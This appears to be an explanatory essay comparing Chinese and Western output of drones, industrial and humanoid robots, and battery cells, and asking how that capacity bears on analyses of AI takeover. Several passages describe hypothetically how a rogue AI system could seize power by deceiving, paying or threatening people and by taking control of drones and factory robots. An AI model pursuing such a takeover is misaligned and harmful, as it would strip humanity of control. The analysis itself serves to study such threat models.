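# China's capacity to make drones, robots and batteries compared with the West's, and its place in analyses of AI takeover

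## The comparison and the question it raises

Chinese factories make millions of civilian drones each year, while Western armed forces order small military drones by the tens of thousands. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, and China makes most of the small ones. After a contest between manufacturers in September 2026, the US Department of Defense planned to buy about 60,000 drones, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and leads in the battery cells that power drones and mobile robots.

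Figures like these mostly come up in arguments about war between states. In *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Urbanski (2026) argues that if machines do most of the fighting in the next conventional war, the winner will be the power that can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. He thinks that power is currently China. The figures also matter to a smaller group of writers who study how an AI system could seize power, because they have to decide whether a country full of drone factories counts as having an automated army.

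### Why takeover analyses count machines

A takeover analysis is a study or scenario of how an AI system acting against human wishes could gain lasting control over people and states. A human who seizes a state relies on followers, such as soldiers who occupy the ministries and police who arrest the opposition. An AI system starts without followers. It might get people to do this work by tricking, paying or threatening them, but wherever people refuse, it needs machines that can use force under its direction. Some takeover analyses therefore examine how automated the world's armed forces are.

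Weapons are only part of what such an AI would need. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a research note from Forethought on how fast robots could multiply once robots build more robots. In it, Forethought remarks that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, and infers that faster industrial growth would, other things equal, let an AI overthrow humanity sooner. The remark is an aside in a note that Forethought itself labels rough, so it is weak evidence about how a takeover would go. But if it is right, there is reason to look at the factories and robots a country could build as well as the weapons it already has.

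### Fielded stock and convertible capacity

Fielded stock means the weapons and military robots that armed forces hold and can use now. Machines on order do not count until they arrive. Urbanski reports that the Pentagon's drone initiative had ordered 22,320 systems and that fewer than 3,000 had arrived by mid-2026.

The rival measure starts from civilian output, the number of drones, robots or battery cells that factories make for ordinary buyers in a year. Convertible capacity is the part of that output that a state could switch to military goods within a stated time. The time matters because every factory has a conversion delay between the decision to switch and the first usable military product. A factory with a six-month delay has no convertible capacity within three months, whatever its size.

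A stock is a count on a given date, while capacity is a rate, so the two are hard to compare. Wars use up drones quickly, which makes capacity the more useful measure. Airforce Technology's *The West strengthens drone supply chains* compares Western purchases with Ukraine's production of 4–5 million drones in 2025. Poland's order of 10,000 Warmates (small drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it) equals about one day of that production, and the 300,000 small drones that the United States plans to buy equal about a month of it. In a fight that lasted only a day, however, the existing stock would matter more than capacity.

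The two measures can rank the same pair of countries in opposite order, as a simple calculation shows. Let S be a country's fielded stock, Q its civilian output per year, c the share of that output that can switch to military production, and d the conversion delay in years. Ignoring losses and ordinary military production, the country has S until the delay has passed, and S + cQ(t − d) at any later time t, measured in years from the decision to convert. Suppose two countries each have a delay of six months and a convertible share of one quarter.

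| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded stock of drones | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Civilian output per year | 100,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Convertible capacity, once switched | 25,000 per year | 1,500,000 per year |
| Military drones after 6 months | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Military drones after 12 months | 212,500 | 770,000 |

Country A leads ten to one in fielded stock, and Country B leads sixty to one in convertible capacity. B overtakes A about seven and a half months after the decision, but this result is sensitive to the delay. If the delay is eleven months instead of six, A is still ahead at the end of the year, by roughly 202,000 to 145,000. A count of civilian output doesn't measure that delay or the convertible share, which I have assumed is a quarter.

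### War potential and latent power

Writers on war have long tried to assess the military value of industry that has not yet been mobilized. In *War Potential of Nations*, Knorr (1956) defined war potential as "all the relevant elements of military strength other than the armed forces themselves" and divided it into economic capacity, the will to fight and the government's administrative skill. The economy supplies people and goods, the will to fight determines how much of them a society will give up, and administrative skill determines how much usable force these resources produce.

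Convertible capacity is a narrow slice of the economic part. Knorr argued in a later encyclopedia article, *Military Power Potential*, that the size of an economy matters less in a crisis than how fast a state can mobilise it. Potential is therefore larger where civilian products already resemble what armies need, and where labour and machinery can switch quickly from making one to making the other. To show how long this takes, he cited Germany, whose output of combat munitions in 1939 was only 20 per cent of its 1944 volume.

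Knorr (1957) had evidence that economic potential matters in war. In *The Concept of Economic Potential for War*, he observed that the fortunes of the Second World War closely followed the ratio of the two sides' munitions output. In the encyclopedia article, he wrote that the coalitions with more people and industry won both world wars, but that this does not prove potential was decisive, because generalship, surprise, morale and geography also decide wars. He also conceded that a large nuclear war would leave no time to mobilise, so only forces ready beforehand would matter. A takeover that succeeded within days would likewise leave little time for a drone factory to contribute.

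John Mearsheimer, a theorist of great-power rivalry, distinguished potential from force more sharply. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer (2001) defines latent power as the wealth and population from which a state can build an army, and military power as the forces it has. China was already his example. He wrote that American leaders worried about it because of its population and fast-modernising economy, even though its military was still relatively weak.

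In most of the chapter's historical cases, a state's military power did not match its wealth. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain held close to 70 per cent of the wealth of Europe's great powers, yet it built no army that could threaten France or Russia, because the Channel would have made such an army nearly useless for attack. In 1942 Germany had an economic advantage of more than three to one over the Soviet Union and spent a slightly larger share of its income on the war. Soviet factories still made 24,446 tanks that year, compared with Germany's 9,200. Mearsheimer thinks this was mainly because the Soviets had organised their economy far better for mass production.

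The type of force matters too. Britain spent its money on ships, which could not conquer a continent. Similarly, a million short-range drones would be of little use against an enemy across an ocean. Mearsheimer concluded that latent power and military power need separate indicators. On that view, a comparison of China with the West should report both measures without converting one into the other.

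Michael Beckley, a political scientist, objected in 2018 to the way scholars measure the latent side. Gross domestic product (GDP) and the usual composite indexes count everything a country produces without subtracting what it must spend on its own people and upkeep. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* presents his alternative, "net" resources, as a better method than either. Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. If two countries have the same GDP but one has 100 million people and the other has a billion, the less populous one scores ten times higher. The formula doesn't apply to drones, since a production line has no population to support. But the objection still applies, because a count of civilian drones can stand for military capacity only if it excludes models that cannot carry a useful load, that jamming would bring down, or that depend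 on parts a rival could withhold.

There is also a case against combining everything into one score. Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014 when its statisticians revised their method, and *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026) points out that many formulas for national power would have rated the country almost twice as powerful as before. Kitchen recommends assessing each domain separately, because the same resource can matter a great deal in one kind of contest and little in another. For drones and robots, that means comparing capacity product by product.

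### Which machines are weapons

Small drones are uncrewed aircraft that one or two people can carry. They include camera quadcopters, which hover on four rotors, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are cheap and fast. A pilot steers an FPV drone through its camera and, in war, usually flies it into the target. Some small drones, like the Warmate, are built as weapons. Camera quadcopters are not, but soldiers can use them as sold to find targets, or fit them with small bombs. Civilian and military products are more similar in this family than in any other, so the argument for convertible capacity is strongest here.

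Larger military drones are designed as weapons or weapon carriers and have no mass-market civilian equivalent. One example is the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. Russia fired more than 50,000 of them at Ukraine in 2025, by Urbanski's count. A state can convert other factories to make such drones, but it cannot simply requisition them from consumer production.

Four-legged robots could become weapons, and a few already have. In February 2026, a state-linked Chinese firm showed one carrying four anti-tank missiles at an arms fair in Riyadh. But Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and haul supplies. He expects the ones that fight to be four-legged machines, aircraft and boats, not humanoids. Humanoid robots are still scarce. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research or publicity, because few can yet do much useful work.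 Humanoids may matter more to a takeover analysis for their labour than for combat. Forethought expects many of the first robots in fully automated factories to be humanoid, since most existing equipment suits human workers.

Industrial robots can help make weapons, but they are not weapons themselves. They are programmable factory machines, usually arms, that weld, lift or assemble, and most are bolted to the floor. Statisticians call the number at work in a country its operational stock. This is easy to confuse with fielded stock, but a country could have two million robot arms and no military robots.

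Battery cells matter less directly, as a component of small drones and mobile robots, and they are a poor guide to how many of those machines a country could build. Denain and Rivière put world battery output at about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, enough to supply a tenfold or even hundredfold rise in robot production, so the world is unlikely to run short of cells. China's lead in cells matters most to countries that have to buy them from China.

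## How many drones each side makes

The estimate of about 16 million drones for 2025 covers the whole world, and Denain and Rivière do not divide it by country. They compare drones with four other types of robot and put recent growth at about 29 per cent a year, or a doubling every 33 months. Estimating China's share requires other evidence, most of it about one company's sales.

### China's share

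That company is DJI, based in Shenzhen, which dominates the market for camera drones. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a chapter on the industry in early 2025 in the Hoover Institution book *The Arsenal of Democracy*, gives it 76 per cent of the global commercial market. The bank Morgan Stanley put DJI's share of the commercial and consumer market at roughly 70 per cent, in a note that Investing.com summarised in *China’s drone production capacity is a significant multiple* (2025). *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, a Georgetown University data brief by Miller, Bresnick and colleagues (2025), gives DJI around 90 per cent of the commercial market for small drones, but only as a reported figure, citing press articles from 2021 and 2024.

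Differing definitions of the market probably explain part of the spread. None of the three estimates is labelled as measuring units or revenue. Because toy drones are so cheap, a company could take three quarters of the market's revenue while making far fewer than three quarters of the drones.

A share of sales also isn't a share of production, since armies that order drones straight from wartime workshops are outside the commercial market. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the radio station WFAE (2026) that Ukraine alone now makes about 6 million drones a year. If DJI made 76 per cent of the world total of 16 million, it made about 12.2 million. Adding the 4–5 million drones that Ukraine made in 2025 brings the sum above 16 million, which leaves nothing for Russia, other Chinese companies or anyone else. Either the world total leaves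 out much of the war production, or DJI's share refers to a smaller market or to revenue.

The evidence supports the looser claim that China makes millions of civilian drones a year and no Western company makes nearly as many. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that they knew of no non-Chinese company making commercial or consumer drones on a scale comparable to DJI's.

Even a perfect count of drones would mix very different machines. DJI's Neo 2, a small camera drone that costs about $209, would count the same as the Reaper, an American aircraft that costs around $30 million, carries guided weapons and can fly for 27 hours. Toys, crop sprayers and FPV drones built to explode would also count as one each. A total made up mostly of FPV drones would be close to a count of weapons, but nobody could judge a country's military prospects from a total made up mostly of toys.

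Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, has estimated China's military potential more directly. Its analysts think China could quickly raise production to 500,000 drones a month, according to Kommersant's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg article about cheap military drones. That is 6 million a year, as many as Ukraine makes now with a far smaller economy. Trent Emeneker, a retired Marine Corps pilot who has managed drone projects for the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that the United States would need twice that number, a million a month, in a major war.

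The Bloomberg estimate is for capacity, whereas the 16 million is for output. Kommersant's summary doesn't specify how soon "quickly" is or which factories would do the work. A measure of convertible capacity needs a conversion time as well as a quantity, so the estimate is incomplete.

### The United States and Europe

Western output is harder to count than Chinese output because many Western makers are small and private. The industry database used by Miller and colleagues lists 187 companies with headquarters in the United States that market drones. Most, and perhaps all, do not disclose their manufacturing capacity, and the brief concludes that there is too little public data to estimate how much the industry could make. American and foreign developers offer 593 models in the United States, and of the 456 with published weights and altitudes, 299 weigh 55 pounds (25 kilograms) or less.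 But a company can list a model and make only a few, so the number of models doesn't show how many drones are made.

The closest figure to a total for American drone production is the number the US Army buys, which was about 50,000 a year in late 2025, according to Investing.com. This excludes purchases by the other armed services, police forces, farmers and hobbyists, and some of the Army's drones may have been made abroad.

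*Unmanned Aerial Systems* says that no producer in the United States or Europe could make high-capability drones in the "multiple thousands", let alone the tens of thousands that a high-intensity war would require. This is probably out of date for simple drones, which at least a few suppliers now seem to make by the thousand. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30,000 from 11 companies, an average of about 2,700 each, and by mid-September three of the companies had delivered their full orders, according to Kommersant.

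That still leaves a very large gap. In July 2026 the Pentagon official in charge of building up the US drone industry acknowledged that its output was a fraction of Ukraine's, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). The best evidence for Europe is still the judgement in *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, which doesn't include a production figure.

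### Taiwan's growth

Outside China and the countries at war, drone production has grown most in Taiwan. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Drone Industry Take Off* (2026) puts production there at roughly 10,000 drones in 2024 and more than 120,000 in 2025. Customs statistics show exports rising even more steeply, from 3,472 drones in 2024 to 122,726 in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *As drone exports surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026). The production and export figures for 2025 are nearly identical, so either Taiwan exports almost all the drones it makes or the production figure is the customs figure rounded off.

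Taiwan exported another 191,373 drones in the first half of 2026, averaging about 43,000 a month in January and February and about 26,000 a month from March to June. War orders tend to be uneven like this. Most of the drones go to Poland and Czechia, and analysts who spoke to AmCham Taiwan think many then go on to Ukraine. Samara Duerr, who studies the industry at a Taiwanese research institute, expects demand to fall if the war ends.

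Taiwan's exports also exceed its stated capacity. In May 2026 an economics ministry official announced a plan to raise capacity from 15,000 drones a month to 100,000 by 2030, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan targets 100,000 drone units a month by 2030* (2026). Yet exports in the first half of 2026 averaged almost 32,000 a month, about twice that capacity, so the ministry and the customs service must be counting different things. One likely reason is that Taiwan typically exports incomplete drones, as Duerr told AmCham Taiwan. Customs officers may count an airframe without its final equipment as a drone, while the ministry may not. If the 2030 target is for finished drones, it amounts to 1.2 million a year, a fifth of the rate that Bloomberg Intelligence thinks China could reach quickly.

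The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, puts the value of Taiwan's drone exports in 2025 at $93 million. That is about $760 for each drone in the customs count, a price that fits small or unfinished machines. The Online Citizen gives the industry's total output for the year as about $408 million. Exports therefore made up nearly all the units but less than a quarter of the value, presumably because costlier military drones and parts account for much of the rest. The Stimson Center's figure for China's drone exports is $3.1 billion, 33 times Taiwan's, but the ratio in number of drones may not be the same, since the average price of a Chinese export may be quite different.

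The table gives the main production figures with what each of them counts.

| Maker | Figure | Year | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 16 million | 2025 | Estimated output of drones | Denain and Rivière |
| DJI | About 70% | 2025 | Share of the commercial and consumer market | *China’s drone production capacity is a significant multiple* |
| DJI | 76% | Early 2025 | Share of the commercial market | *Unmanned Aerial Systems* |
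| DJI | About 90% | Press reports, 2021 and 2024 | Share of the commercial market for small drones | Miller and colleagues |
| China | 500,000 a month | 2026 | Rate that China could reach "quickly" | Bloomberg Intelligence, in Kommersant |
| United States | About 50,000 a year | 2025 | Purchases by the US Army | *China’s drone production capacity is a significant multiple* |
| US and European companies | Below "multiple thousands" each | Early 2025 | Capacity for high-capability drones | *Unmanned Aerial Systems* |
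| Taiwan | About 10,000, then over 120,000 | 2024, 2025 | Output of drones | AmCham Taiwan |
| Taiwan | 122,726 | 2025 | Exports, many of them incomplete drones | Focus Taiwan |
| Taiwan | 15,000 a month | 2026 | Capacity stated by the ministry | The Online Citizen |
| Ukraine | About 6 million a year | 2026 | Wartime output | WFAE |

### Quantity against quality

In 2025, several people who write about AI risk debated whether counts like these measure military strength. The sceptics argued that a country's present output is a poor guide to how many drones it could make, and how good they would be, if its government decided that drones mattered. They expected the United States to do well in such a contest because American companies build much of the world's most advanced military equipment and the government has a great deal of money to spend. They also thought that the American market was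 healthier than China's and would respond faster to mass orders. The leading sceptic put only about 65 per cent on the American market being strong enough to produce a long-run advantage in drone manufacturing if the government spent heavily.

US defence spending is about $1 trillion a year. If all of it went on drones, it would buy 100 million at $10,000 each or 10 million at $100,000 each. The sceptics thought even 10 million might be past the point where extra drones add much. Their opponents replied that new American designs cost more than $100,000. The Switchblade 600, a 15-kilogram drone of the same type as the Warmate, costs around that much, but the United States sold Taiwan 291 of a newer type, the ALTIUS-600M-V, for $300 million, or about $1 million each. At that price, $1 trillion would buy only 1 million drones. The true price is probably somewhat lower, because export packages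 usually include launchers, training and spare parts.

The number of drones a defence budget could buy therefore varies a hundredfold with the assumed price. The calculation also ignores factory capacity. Spending $1 trillion on $10,000 drones would mean buying 100 million of them, which is more than six years of world output at the 2025 rate. No government would spend its entire defence budget on drones. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the proposed US budget for the next fiscal year contains about $17 billion for buying uncrewed systems, according to Kommersant. That would pay for 1.7 million drones at $10,000, 170,000 at $100,000 or 17,000 at $1 million.

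The evidence on price since then favours the sceptics. The Pentagon's order for 30,000 drones was worth $150 million, or $5,000 each, half the lowest price in the original argument. These drones are simpler than a Switchblade but closer to what Ukraine makes in bulk. Chinese drones are still cheaper. AmCham Taiwan cites an estimate that DJI charges 50 to 70 per cent less than American makers for comparable systems, so the same sum buys two to three times as many Chinese drones. A country that outspends its rival could make up for a price gap of that size, though not so easily for a hundredfold one.

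Defenders of quantity also compared weapons by cost per kilogram. American tanks and infantry fighting vehicles cost roughly $100–200 per kilogram and artillery shells about $20, while the Switchblade drone costs nearly $6,700. The same money therefore buys more than 300 times as much weight in shells as in Switchblades. This comparison alone is unfair to drones, because gunners may need many shells to hit what one guided drone can hit.

 

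The comparison is fairer between expensive and cheap drones, since both are guided. Suppose an expensive drone costs P and destroys its target with probability Q, while a cheap one costs p and succeeds with probability q. The expensive drone is better value only if Q/q is greater than P/p. If the expensive drone costs $100,000 and the cheap one $5,000, the expensive one must be more than 20 times as likely to succeed. Since no probability can exceed 1, this is impossible whenever the cheap drone succeeds more than one time in 20. The expensive drone is then worth buying only for targets that cheap drones cannot reach or damage.

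Spending more on a drone can improve its range and payload only so far, because physics limits both and all the makers use much the same batteries and propellers. A more expensive drone can still be faster, more accurate and harder to jam, with more onboard AI. The defenders of quantity accepted that these advantages would matter more once lasers and automatic guns became standard defences. But they argued that for now armies prefer to have more drones, and they pointed to Russian makers who had replaced carbon-fibre propellers with wooden ones to save money.

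Later purchases fit this view. In *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*, Livingstone (2026) describes a market for drones that bring down other drones, where price advantages are now measured in thousands of dollars rather than millions, as they once were. A lead in quality can also be brief. According to *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, many of the drones the United States sent to Ukraine became largely ineffective after a few weeks of combat because Russian forces adapted to them.

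Another reply to the sceptics was that a country that makes most of the world's small drones will probably learn to make the best ones, because most advanced products are refined from cruder ones. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* describes one way volume helps. Injection moulding, which shapes heated plastic in prefabricated moulds, lowers the cost of a drone's body and improves its performance, but the moulds pay off only over a long production run. A $500,000 set of moulds, to take an invented figure, would add $50 to the cost of each drone in a run of 10,000, but only 50 cents in a run of a million. DJI and its Chinese rival Autel had enough civilian customers to justify the investment, but American military suppliers did not. Ukrainian makers use fibreglass moulding, which takes more labour.

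The sceptics gave software as a counterexample. American companies write the best software for almost every industry, including industries that are much larger in other countries, so a specialised and inventive sector may matter more than a big one. The analogy is weak for small drones. Morgan Stanley's analysts say the United States lags in the cheap, high-volume part of the market, which they compare to consumer electronics. China also seems to have a working market there, since DJI competes with other Chinese companies at home and wins customers abroad. The sceptics' argument is stronger for larger military drones, and *Unmanned Aerial Systems* expects the United States to stay at or near the cutting edge of drone technology as a whole.

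It is not yet clear whether large orders can produce a large American industry. Taiwan's twelvefold rise in a year is encouraging for the sceptics because it followed foreign demand and happened outside China, but it started from a tiny base and still relies on Chinese battery cells. *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) reports that experts see the Pentagon's drone contest as part of a wider change in how it buys technology and cultivates new companies. Private investors were already interested, and Miller and colleagues found that these investors' deals were concentrated among makers of smaller drones.

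But eight of the 11 companies in the contest's first round had not completed their orders by mid-September, although the contracts allowed five months from March. Money is also slow to reach the makers. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blamed outdated rules and procurement processes for the American lag, according to The Spokesman-Review. Taiwan has a similar problem. Lee Hsi-min, a retired admiral who once led its armed forces, told AmCham Taiwan that the military typically needs one to two years to get from a stated requirement to an approved budget, before it buys any drones. Ukrainian makers, by contrast, revise their designs from month to month.

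Distance may limit the military value of China's many drones more than quality does. The small quadcopters used in Ukraine fly between 2 and 7 kilometres from their operators, and *Unmanned Aerial Systems* expresses doubt that such battery-powered drones would matter in a Pacific war except close to shore. Miller and colleagues write that the United States would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of FPV drones for a war like Ukraine's, while the Pentagon's programme for the Pacific has mainly sought thousands of larger drones with longer range. An AI system that took control of drones already inside the country where it was seizing power would not need to cross an ocean, so their short range would matter less than in a war between China and the United States.

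## How many robots and batteries each side makes

Industrial robots are easier to count than drones because a trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, has compiled figures on them for three decades. Its September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of new installations worldwide. In 2024 they installed 295,000, or 54 per cent. The United States was the second-largest market in 2025, with almost 38,500 installations, about a ninth of China's total. The federation reports that this was 12 per cent more than in 2024, which implies about 34,000 American installations that year.

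Robot installations in Europe, by contrast, are falling. Germany installed fewer than 25,000 robots, which was 41 per cent of the European Union's total, so the EU as a whole installed about 60,000. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that this was an 11 per cent fall.

| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
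| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| European Union | About 60,000 | −11% | 231 |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany (also in the EU total) | Under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 132 |

The number of robots in use changes more slowly than the number installed each year. China had 2,027,000 in use in 2024, according to its state news agency (Xinhua, 2025), about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which had the next most. Worldwide, the number in use grew by 9 per cent in 2025 to 5 million, a rise of about 410,000. Factories installed 603,000 robots that year, so they must have retired about 190,000, or 4 per cent of what they had. If Chinese factories retired the same share, China ended 2025 with roughly 2.3 million robots, nearly half of the world's total. The true number may be a little higher,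 because so many of China's robots are new.

The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029, to between 430,000 and 520,000 robots a year. It forecasts 806,000 worldwide that year, so China's share would stay close to its current level.

Most of the new Chinese robots went to three industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists 96,400 in electronics, 78,900 in car factories and 78,700 in metal and machinery. The last two figures grew by 38 and 44 per cent. A small drone has more in common with a phone than with a car, so electronics factories would probably need to change their equipment the least to make drones. Car and machinery plants make products closer to armoured vehicles and munitions.

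### Robots per worker

China has far more robots than any other country, but it also has far more factory workers. Robot density adjusts for this by dividing the operational stock by the number of people who work in manufacturing:

density = 10,000 × robots at work ÷ manufacturing workers

Sources give two very different figures for China's robot density. The International Federation of Robotics put it at 470 for 2023, well above the American 295, and many reports repeated the claim that China had overtaken the United States. The federation now gives 166 for 2024, which ranks China 22nd in the world, while the American figure is 307.

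China's reported robot density fell by about two thirds in a year because the number of workers in the denominator changed. The Substack writer ameliakmichael worked out the old denominator in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*. A stock of about 1.76 million robots and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers imply 37 million workers. That is close to the 35.8 million whom China's statistical yearbook lists in "urban non-private units", a category left over from the command economy that omits private companies and rural ones. China's 2023 census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. Dividing the 2023 stock by the 105 million employees gives a density of 167.

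The federation's new figure of 166 is close to that estimate, as ameliakmichael points out, but this is partly luck. A stock of 2,027,000 robots and a density of 166 imply about 122 million workers, so the federation seems to have included the self-employed. It also reports that China's density grew by 17 per cent in 2024, which would put the 2023 figure at about 142, not 167. Either denominator is defensible, and with either, China has roughly half as many robots per worker as the United States.

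Robot density, the number of robots per factory worker, is a poor measure of how much a country can produce, because China's 120 million factory workers can make an enormous quantity of goods with few robots per worker. It is a better measure of how far the factories could run without people. China has one industrial robot for every 60 factory workers, the United States one for every 33 and Germany one for every 22. Even South Korea, which has the highest density, has about eight workers per robot. An AI system that gained control of every robot in China's factories would still need most of the people who work beside them.

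### Using robots and making them

Installation figures include imported robots, so they don't show how many a country makes. Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the robots that China installed in 2025, or 55 per cent. Their sales grew by 15 per cent, but their share slipped from 57 per cent because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27 per cent. Chinese brands still sold about five times as many robots at home as American factories bought from all suppliers. The change over the past decade is larger. China imported nearly three quarters of its robots ten years ago, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026).

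Chinese brands' share varies widely between industries. In 2024 they supplied 31 per cent of the robots in China's car industry, 59 per cent in electronics, 80 per cent in food and drink, and reportedly all of those in textiles. Grant-Chapman and colleagues attribute these differences to competition. Japanese and European companies have sold robots to carmakers for decades and are hard to displace, whereas Chinese companies face almost no foreign rivals in newer markets. The newer markets are also less stable. According to Popa, robot installations in 2025 fell by 37 per cent in China's food industry and by 92 per cent in textiles. If a war cut China off from foreign suppliers, its car plants would have the most trouble adding robots, though their existing robots would keep working as long as spare parts lasted.

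A robot's brand is also an imperfect guide to where it was made. Foreign companies build robots in China too, so Chinese factories must make more than the 195,000 that Chinese brands sold at home, even before exports. Those home sales alone equaled almost a third of world installations, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics. The federation still called Japan "the world's predominant robot manufacturing country" in its density release. Its public figures count robots where factories install them, so they do not show whether China has since overtaken Japan.

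China's output of industrial robots grew by 28 per cent in 2025, about twice as fast as Chinese brands' sales at home. Exports and foreign-owned plants could explain the gap, but so could exaggeration. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese companies can collect subsidies by overstating how many robots they buy, and that start-ups have a motive to inflate their orders. They regard sales outside China as the better test. Chinese makers should sell well abroad if cost is what decides sales, since the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

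### Humanoid and four-legged robots

China's lead over American makers is much wider in humanoids than in factory robots, though the numbers are tiny. According to figures from the research firm Omdia in Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, AgiBot of Shanghai shipped more than 5,100 humanoids that year and Unitree of Hangzhou shipped 4,200. The American companies Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla shipped between 150 and 500 each. Even if all three shipped 500, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about six times as many. IDC (2026), a market research company, put the Chinese share of world humanoid shipments in 2025 at 95 per cent.

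Estimates of the world total of humanoids vary widely. Omdia gives AgiBot 39 per cent of the market, which implies a total of about 13,000. Denain and Rivière estimate 16,000. The robotics federation's first count, published in September 2026, was only about 7,000. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the 7,000 are robots taller than 140 centimetres that their makers intend for professional work other than research and entertainment. The federation also excludes consumer and military models, but it does not require legs, so a human-shaped torso on wheels can qualify.

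Sales have grown quickly since then. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, with 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, in line with Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks too high, since makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last three months.

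Other counts for the first half of the year differ by more than half. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares Counterpoint's figure with 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese vendors. The alliance has an obvious interest in a high number. Estimates of China's share also differ, from more than 97 per cent in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) to 77.9 per cent of nearly 25,000 in IDC's data for the same months, reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). IDC probably counts robots delivered in China, whoever made them. If so, the two shares would be consistent with Chinese companies making almost all humanoids and exporting about a fifth of them.

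In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, more than 60 per cent of humanoids still went to entertainment, research and "data production" (using robots to generate training data for AI models). Another 19 per cent worked as guides or in shops and similar places. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent, a combined total of about 4,000 robots. The world's factories install that many ordinary industrial robots in less than three days.

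The share of humanoids used in industry is low but rising. IDC found that more than 85 per cent of deployments in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Even in the car industry, an early adopter, plants are testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers", according to Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Some demand also comes from the Chinese state. China Mobile, a state-affiliated telephone company and Unitree investor, bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and other Chinese makers in 2025.

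Lack of autonomy is the main limit on what humanoids can do. The federation's September 2026 release describes most applications as specialised and often dependent on a remote human operator. This matters more for a takeover analysis than the sales figures do, because a humanoid that a person has to steer adds nothing to the workforce of an AI system without human followers, unless the AI can steer it about as well as the person does. If AI systems learn to steer humanoids that well, the ones already sold could become useful quite suddenly, but there would still be only some tens of thousands of them.

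Four-legged robots are more common than humanoids, with about 81,000 made in 2025. Denain and Rivière attribute the growth to demand for inspection, security and surveillance, and they regard it as a more reliable trend than the growth in humanoids. Unitree has about 40 per cent of the market, or some 32,000 robots, and other Chinese companies make them too, so China's share is at least that large. Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics, the best-known American maker, by more than 90 per cent, and their cheapest models cost about $1,600. Like the drone totals, the figure of 81,000 includes both machines that can patrol a power station and ones that are closer to toys. The world made about 200 drones for every four-legged robot.

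### Battery cells

China's share of battery production is about as high as its share of the camera-drone market, and much better documented. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, tracks the industry each year. Its *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts world capacity for lithium-ion cells at more than 4 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year at the end of 2025, with more than 80 per cent of it in China. The European Union and the United States have 6 to 7 per cent each, or roughly 240 to 280 million kWh. Their capacity grew by about 50 per cent in 2025, twice as fast as China's, but China added far more capacity.

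China's share of output is also above 80 per cent. World output was about 2 billion kWh on Denain and Rivière's estimate, so the industry runs at around half its capacity. Some of the unused half could presumably meet a sudden order, but not all of it, because the capacity figures are what plants are designed to make, and most plants need more than five years to get near that level. Plants in Europe and the United States take even longer, where trained workers are scarce and equipment makers are often far away. New producers also scrap much of their early output, whereas Chinese plants can on average sell well over 90 per cent of what they make. The IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) puts Western production costs at up to 50 per cent above China's, without counting subsidies.

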